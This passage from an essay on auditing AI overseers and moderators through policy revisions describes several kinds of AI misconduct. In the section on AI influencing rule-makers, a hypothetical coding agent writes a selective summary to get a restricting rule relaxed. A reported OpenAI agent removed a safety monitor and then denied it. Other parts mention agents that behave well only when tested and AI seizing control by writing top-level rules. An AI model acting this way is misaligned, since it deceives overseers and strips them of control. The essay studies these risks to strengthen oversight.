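These percentages are based on few pages. The increase in GPT-5's refusals on abortion came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". The researchers therefore tested several pages 100 more times each to see whether the changes could be noise.

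| Page | Earlier result | Explicit refusals in 100 new runs |
|---|---|---|
| "History of abortion" | Regularly refused | 100 |
| "Abortion" | Newly refused | 88 |
| "Anti-abortion movements" | Not refused | 75 |
| "Skilled worker" (a control) | Not refused | 0 |

The page on anti-abortion movements shows why a single answer is weak evidence. The model had repeated the page in the regular tests but refused it in three quarters of the new runs. Either it had repeated the page earlier by chance, or it had changed in the meantime. Dai and colleagues concluded that refusals on abortion had probably increased. The evidence for a lasting change on Israel is weaker because the repeated runs used other pages.

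The researchers also changed their method on August 15. GPT-4.1's refusals often cited the length of the text, so the researchers began shortening those texts to 19,000 characters and trying again. These retries could only lower the number of refusals, so they can't explain the increases that followed. But they might make part of a decline between July and late August look like a change in the model.

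Even when a change in refusals was well established, its cause was unclear. In September 2025, OpenAI might have revised its policy on abortion, changed a separate filter, or updated the model for another purpose and accidentally made it more cautious. These would all have looked the same from outside, because AI Watchman could not run the new model with the old instructions or the old model with the new ones. Dai and colleagues noted that Texas legislators were passing a bill on abortion medication that same week, and wrote that they could "only speculate" about a connection. The timing is suggestive, but with 421 topics under observation, some changes will coincide with events in the news by chance.

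They also could not rely on the models' own explanations. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, giving the page's length as the reason, but it had repeated longer pages more than 380 times. Such an explanation does not prove what caused the verdict, and neither does the written reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard.

### The records an audit needs

A company can answer these questions about its own judges if it saves the right information before that information is lost. Pinterest already keeps much of it. For each daily run, Dobi and colleagues' system stores the identity and weight of every sampled post, along with the AI model's label and the versions of the instructions, policy and model that produced it. According to *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026), the company ties every label to a fixed version of the policy and saves fixed versions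 of its test sets. It sometimes relabels old posts under a newer policy to compare periods.

An audit of a revision also has to cover human moderators, enforcement and the origin of the new rule.

| Record | What the auditor can tell apart with it |
|---|---|
| The posts as the judges saw them, and each post's chance of entering the sample | Changed judgment and changed content |
| Every policy version with its date, including internal guidance and worked examples | A revision and drift |
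| When each moderator or model received the new version | A stale verdict and a misreading of the new rule |
| The model version, settings and full instructions, or the moderator's training history | A changed judge and a changed policy |
| The findings and other facts that the judges relied on | Changed circumstances and changed judgment |
| Repeated verdicts on some of the same posts | Drift and noise |
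| Reference answers under both policies from the people who wrote them | A faithful reading of the new rule and a lenient one |
| Search settings and the certainty required for removal | Changed judgment and changed effort |
| Who approved the revision, and why | A legitimate revision and a corrupted one |

The company should record decisions to allow posts as carefully as decisions to remove them. It should also collect some of these verdicts before the revision takes effect, while moderators still know the old rule and have not absorbed the new one.

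Keeping the posts is harder, since they may contain personal information or material that the company has to delete by law. Pinterest limits how long it keeps its samples and labels. Once a post is deleted, an auditor can still count the old verdict on it but can no longer ask today's overseer to judge it, so any comparison that needs the post has to be made before then.

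## Whether the moderation case carries over to AI oversight

An AI developer can keep the same records about its overseers as a platform keeps about its moderators. Whether it can read them in the same way depends on this argument:

1. A verdict is correct or incorrect only relative to a standard.
2. Those in charge of the standard may revise it.
3. Some revisions reverse the correct verdict on some items.
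4. On those items, an overseer who follows the revision will disagree with a snapshot that followed the old standard.
5. Therefore disagreement with a snapshot is not by itself evidence of corruption.

The first four steps establish that an uncorrupted overseer will sometimes disagree with its snapshot, so disagreement can't prove corruption. Evidence is weaker than proof, however, and the last step depends on how likely each kind of overseer is to disagree:

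odds of corruption afterwards = odds before × P(disagreement | corrupted) / P(disagreement | not corrupted)

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 5 percent chance that an overseer is corrupted. On items that no revision affects, an uncorrupted overseer disagrees with its snapshot 4 percent of the time because of noise, and a corrupted one disagrees 12 percent of the time. A single disagreement on one of these items triples the odds of corruption and raises its probability to about 14 percent. On items that a revision reverses, both might disagree 95 percent of the time, so a disagreement leaves the probability at 5 percent. If the auditor knows only that a revision reversed a fifth of the items, a disagreement on a random item raises the probability to about 6 percent. The argument therefore holds, provided that "by itself" means "before anyone has checked whether a revision called for the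 change".

The moderation case does not show that any particular change in an overseer's verdicts is legitimate. Suppose somebody bribes an overseer to approve an AI agent's risky file deletions, and the developer happens to relax its rule on deletions a week later. The overseer's new verdicts now match the policy, but the bribe still causes them. An auditor could give the overseer the old policy again and see whether it returns to its old verdicts, as in the four-cell comparison.

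The first premise also covers less of AI oversight than of content moderation, because overseers often have to judge whether a program works or an answer is true. A developer can revise how heavily overseers should penalize a false answer but can't make the answer true, so a revised standard wouldn't explain why an overseer started accepting wrong sums as right.

### Revised standards for judging AI output

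OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI trains models towards it and evaluates them against it, so it gives overseers a versioned policy to judge by. The company released it in May 2024 and updated it in February and April 2025, according to *SpecEval* (2025). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe four more revisions between September 2025 and August 2026, and another followed on October 29, 2026.

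Each rule in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a level of authority. Neither users nor developers can override a root-level rule. They can override a user-level rule explicitly, and a guideline either explicitly or by implication. For example, someone who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly permitted swearing. Moving a rule between levels can therefore change verdicts even if its wording stays the same.

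The table gives one output for each of three revisions. The verdicts follow from the published changes and do not come from OpenAI's own grading.

| Revision | AI output | Verdict before | Verdict after |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | A reply that encourages a lonely user to rely on the chatbot instead of friends | No specific rule against it | Violates a root-level rule |
| December 2025 | A violent, immersive role-play with a 15-year-old | Depends on the rules for all users | Violates the new rules for teenagers |
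| October 2026 | An agent's disruptive changes, after the user explicitly waived the usual care about side effects | Violates a root-level rule | Acceptable unless another rule forbids it |

OpenAI justified the December revision in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) by saying that teenagers have different developmental needs. An auditor who compared replies without knowing the users' ages could mistake two correct verdicts for a contradiction, as with the photographs of bare chests on Instagram.

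The third row is open to dispute. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and regretted that OpenAI had moved control of side effects from root to user level, but also reported the opinion of Opus, an AI model, that the move changed nothing in practice because of what users could already do. If so, the earlier verdict should also have been "acceptable".

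OpenAI also retired most of its detailed style guidance in October 2026 but kept a strong default of approaching questions objectively, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). It removed the sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious as well, and Mowshowitz objected that loving humanity is not a matter of style. An overseer who used to mark down an incurious answer may no longer have grounds to do so.

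Revisions also affect comparisons between AI models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports that newer models comply better, but notes that judging older models by more recent policies has a small effect on the comparison. Some of an older model's failures may be violations of rules that did not exist when OpenAI trained it.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its equivalent document a constitution. It published the first version in May 2023 and replaced it on January 21, 2026. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses the new version directly in training, including to rank responses. A ranking is a verdict on two or more responses, and revising the constitution can reverse their order.

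Anthropic made the change partly because Claude had struggled to apply the earlier guidelines to new situations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026). Azar describes a shift from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, while Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) calls the earlier versions softer guidelines. Both can be right, because Anthropic added a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make biological weapons, and left more to judgment elsewhere.

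For example, the new 2026 constitution criticizes a hypothetical rule that Claude should always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't serve the person. An overseer with that rule would rank a reply containing the recommendation above a more useful one without it, and an overseer with the new constitution might do the reverse. An auditor could work out the new ranking from the text alone with Meta's tiers, but not with the constitution, because the overseer has to judge what serves the person.

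The Guardian reported in September 2025 that Google had also changed its instructions to the contractors who rate its AI's answers. One rater said that the model previously could not use racial slurs at all, but could now repeat a slur that the user had typed. The verdict on such a reply would change from "violation" to "no violation", while a reply that introduced the slur would remain a violation. Google said that its hate speech policies had not changed. That could be true of its public policies even if the raters' instructions were different, just as Meta could change moderators' verdicts by editing a word list.

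An earlier change at Google affected who gives the verdict. Raters could no longer skip prompts that required specialized knowledge, according to TechTwisted's *Google Contractors Required to Rate Gemini AI Responses Beyond Their Expertise*, which summarizes a TechCrunch report. A chemist might reject a faulty chemistry answer that a rater without chemistry training would approve. In that case, Google would have deliberately changed the verdict by changing r, while the standard for a correct answer stayed the same.

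### When the AI has influenced the people who revise the standard

The argument assumes that the people in charge of the standard decided for themselves to change it. Unlike a post under moderation, an AI system under oversight can take part in that decision by answering the rule-makers' questions, summarizing their evidence and drafting the new text.

Suppose a developer asks its coding agent to summarize a year of complaints about a rule that restricts the agent. The summary is accurate but omits the cases in which the rule prevented damage, and the managers relax the rule after reading it. An auditor using the four-cell comparison would correctly attribute the whole change in verdicts to the revision but miss the agent's influence on that revision, just as auditors would miss an advertiser's secret influence on a platform's managers.

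Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, described this danger in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018). Machine learning systems often fail on unfamiliar inputs, and Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be more robust. Even an AI that sincerely tried to help might produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai also considered AI systems that manipulate people on purpose, and thought attackers would have an advantage. An attacker can train a system to change people's views because success is easy to measure. Training a system to defend people is harder because nobody has a clear way to distinguish manipulation from useful information.

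Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, drew a related distinction in *Decoupling deliberation from competition* (2021). Deliberation includes thinking about what we want, learning about the world and resolving disagreements, while competition includes making money, fighting for power and running campaigns to persuade people. Christiano feared that competition, increasingly carried out by AI systems, would derail deliberation. In these terms, a developer that relaxed a safety rule because its agents had become slower than a rival's would be responding to competition, even if nobody had deceived it. The developer might have good reasons for the new rule, but it would need to check whether it would still endorse them if it had no rival.

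One reply is that influence from an AI does not always corrupt a revision. OpenAI used to advise its models to show their work before answering hard questions that involve calculations, but later models learned to do this without the advice. OpenAI cites that advice as an example of a rule that compensated for earlier models' limitations, and in August 2026 it removed outdated guidance for models that predate step-by-step reasoning. The models' behavior gave OpenAI a legitimate reason to revise the rules. If every such influence disqualified a revision, developers could never improve a standard by watching how AI systems behave.

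In *The Value Change Problem* (2023), a series of essays, AI safety researcher Nora Ammann argues that people's values can change legitimately, including under outside influence. Ammann considers a change illegitimate to the extent that the process undermines the person's ability to direct or resist it. Somebody who works at learning to appreciate a new kind of music keeps that ability, while a member of a cult that cuts off outside contacts loses much of it. Applying this test to the coding agent would mean checking whether the managers could read the original complaints, could later restore the rule, and knew that the agent had written the summary.

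The reply saves the argument, because under the second premise only properly made revisions have authority. But the auditor then has to investigate the rule-makers as well as the overseers, and this is harder with an AI than it was at Meta. Political pressure on platforms left letters and internal messages that a congressional committee could publish, while an AI's influence may be spread over thousands of ordinary conversations, none of which looks improper on its own.

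The AI's evidence may also be false. In October 2026, OpenAI said that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). A developer shouldn't rely on such an agent to say whether monitoring is necessary.

### Judgment that nobody has written down

Developers often show a rater two replies and ask which one is better, without specifying every quality that matters. In such cases there may be no text to revise. OpenAI doubts that explicit rules can ever cover everything important about a model's behavior, and expects trust to depend increasingly on skills such as communicating uncertainty and avoiding bad surprises.

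A standard can exist without being fully written down. A music teacher can tell students that expression will count for more and accuracy for less starting next term. The students still couldn't calculate their marks, but they would know that the standard had changed, when, and in which direction. An AI developer can do the same with a dated note and a few pairs of replies that show how the preferred answer has changed. Xiaohongshu's experts did something similar when they relabeled old posts in the CaseLaw system's library.

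A developer can't defend a shift in verdicts by citing its right to revise the standard if nobody announced a revision. Suppose that raters gradually come to prefer confident answers to cautious ones, though their instructions have only ever asked for "the better reply". With no revision for an auditor to cite, the shift counts as drift until someone finds its cause. An overseer with a one-line instruction can therefore rely less on the moderation case than one with thousands of words of guidance.

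Developers should not write everything down, because doing so risks what Ammann calls "value collapse", in which people rely on simplified, explicit versions of their values and lose sight of what those versions leave out. For example, raters told to reward warmth might start counting sympathetic phrases and stop noticing whether the reply helped. A developer can avoid some of this by recording what it changed and why, and leaving the rest to the raters' judgment.

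### A new rule written to excuse old verdicts

A company that discovers drift in its overseers can correct them or rewrite the standard to match them. When training accidentally teaches an OpenAI model behavior that conflicts with the Model Spec, the company says it treats this as a serious bug and works "either to adjust behavior or the Model Spec". Changing the Model Spec may be right if the unexpected behavior is better. But a developer could also change the document to avoid an expensive correction, and then present the drift as a deliberate change in policy.

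The date of a revision limits which verdicts it can excuse. If an overseer starts approving a type of answer in March and the developer first permits it on June 1, the revision can justify only the approvals given from that date on. OpenAI similarly argues that published rules constrain change because any change has to be explicit.

The order of events is also informative. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behavior up to three months ahead of the present. If a company works this way, the text should normally change before the verdicts do, and a rule that appears months after the verdicts it permits deserves more scrutiny. But the public record can be misleading, because OpenAI also says that much of its writing translates existing work on behavior and safety into simpler language. An internal policy may have been in force long before the public could read it, as with the exceptions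 that Meta published in January 2025. An auditor needs the internal dates to tell whether a rule was already in force when the verdicts changed or was written afterwards to justify them.

The auditor can't tell from dates whether the developer should have adopted the rule in June, but can look at what else the rule implies. Suppose raters have become tolerant of slurs against one nationality when the AI repeats them from a user's message. The developer then adopts a general rule that repetition is acceptable because the user supplied the word. Applied consistently, this rule also requires raters who still penalize repeated slurs against other nationalities to change their verdicts. If the developer enforces it only where the raters had already drifted, the rule is probably an excuse for the drift. A rule worded to fit exactly the drifted verdicts would be even more suspicious, unless the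 developer could explain why those cases were different.

### Criteria that change during grading

Judges also revise their criteria without meaning to excuse anything. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues studied people who graded an AI model's outputs to build automatic checks. The participants needed criteria for grading, but had to grade some outputs to find out what those criteria were. Shankar and colleagues called the resulting changes "criteria drift". Some participants added a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted an existing criterion to fit what the model tended to produce.

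Later studies observed similar behavior. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) tested Attune, a tool that derives scoring criteria from the items themselves. One participant with a criterion for blood loss added one for age after noticing that blood loss is more dangerous for children. Another, who was scoring essays, added criteria for opening hooks and grammatical errors. In *iRULER* (2026), people applied their own scoring guides to real writing, found logical flaws in the guides and made the descriptions of each level more precise.

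These changes are a problem for the argument because they happen before anyone has revised the standard. The verdict on a child's injury might change on Monday, while the written criteria stay the same until Friday. For a moderator, this would count as drift, even though the new verdict may be better. An auditor who treated every change without a revision as corruption could wrongly accuse a careful judge.

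The participant who added age could do so because the criteria were the participant's own. A contractor who rates answers for Google has no authority to change the criteria, but can report that the instructions overlook something and let the people in charge decide whether to change them. Until they do, the contractor should keep applying the old criterion and note the disagreement. If the developer adopts a new criterion, it can regrade earlier items so that their verdicts don't reflect only the judge's first thoughts.

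Judges may also hide a change of mind. One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study gave an output a bad grade to be consistent with earlier grades, despite not believing the output was bad. Comparing that grade with a snapshot would have shown perfect agreement and missed the change. A separate box for the judge's own opinion would have revealed the change without altering the official verdict.

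It is also unclear how much judges learn from the outputs and how much the particular outputs distract them. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raised this question after finding that experts and ordinary users dropped some of their earlier concerns while reviewing outputs, possibly because concrete examples narrowed their attention. AI models that wrote criteria showed a similar tendency, so replacing the human judges with AI models would not remove the problem.

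An AI could change the standard judges use without persuading anyone. If it seldom made one kind of mistake during the review, judges might drop the criterion covering that mistake, and then not penalize the AI when it made the mistake later. A developer can test for this by asking judges to write their criteria before they see any outputs, then showing outputs from different models to randomly chosen groups. Criteria that all the groups add are more likely to reflect something important about the task. If only the group that saw a certain model's outputs drops a criterion, the developer should keep it until someone has checked why the group dropped it.

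### Who could approve a revision

All four objections make it important to have someone outside the AI's influence who can approve a revision, but such a person is hard to find. At OpenAI, anyone on the staff can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a broad group from research, product, safety, policy, legal and other teams approves the final version. A mixed group is less likely to share one department's interests. But its members presumably use OpenAI's models in their work, so the models could still influence all of them.

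Outsiders may be no less exposed, because they use AI systems too. They also have little independent guidance on writing model specs, as Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*. An outside panel could still help if it received the original evidence instead of an AI's summary, and if the developer needed its consent to adopt the revision. The Oversight Board has no such veto over Meta's policies.

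A snapshot of an AI overseer comes closest to an approver with no exposure. If the developer saved it before training the system now under oversight, that system can't have influenced it. The snapshot could compare the old and new rules and list the verdicts that would change. But it might share the new system's flaws, especially if the developer built one from the other, and it would lack recent facts. People the new system had already influenced could also choose what to ask the snapshot and how to describe the situation. A snapshot is therefore more useful for raising objections than for granting approval.

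People can write down in advance what would justify a change, even though they can't restore an earlier state of themselves. Before deploying an agent, a developer could state that it will relax the rule on deletions only if human engineers find fewer than a certain number of harmful deletions in a random sample. The agent can't alter this condition by persuading someone later. But the agent can still affect the result by behaving well only when it detects a test, and the condition may measure the wrong thing.

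In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagined a more ambitious approach, a chain that starts with a person we trust today. This person chooses safe circumstances in which a successor, perhaps the same person a day later, can think further, and the successor then chooses the circumstances for the next. The chain is meant to let judgment improve without ever handing it to someone the AI has corrupted. They proposed it as a way to define what an AI should aim for, not as a company procedure, but it suggests that in practice people should choose the next approvers and their sources of information before the AI has had a chance to influence either.

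Complete isolation could also cause problems, because someone who had never seen an AI agent at work might not understand why a rule about side effects matters, or might approve one that no agent could follow. Developers could instead have people who work closely with the AI propose and explain revisions, while people with less exposure decide whether to approve them. The second group should see paired verdicts on real cases that humans have selected, and should be able to withdraw its approval later.

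The strictest procedure should apply to rules about oversight. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* warns that whoever can write the top-level rules, potentially including an AI, could take control of the system. Overseers can notice when a flawed revision makes a model's answers less curious and ask for the old rule back, but if a revision stops them from checking whether agents disable their monitors, they may never see the evidence that would lead them to object.
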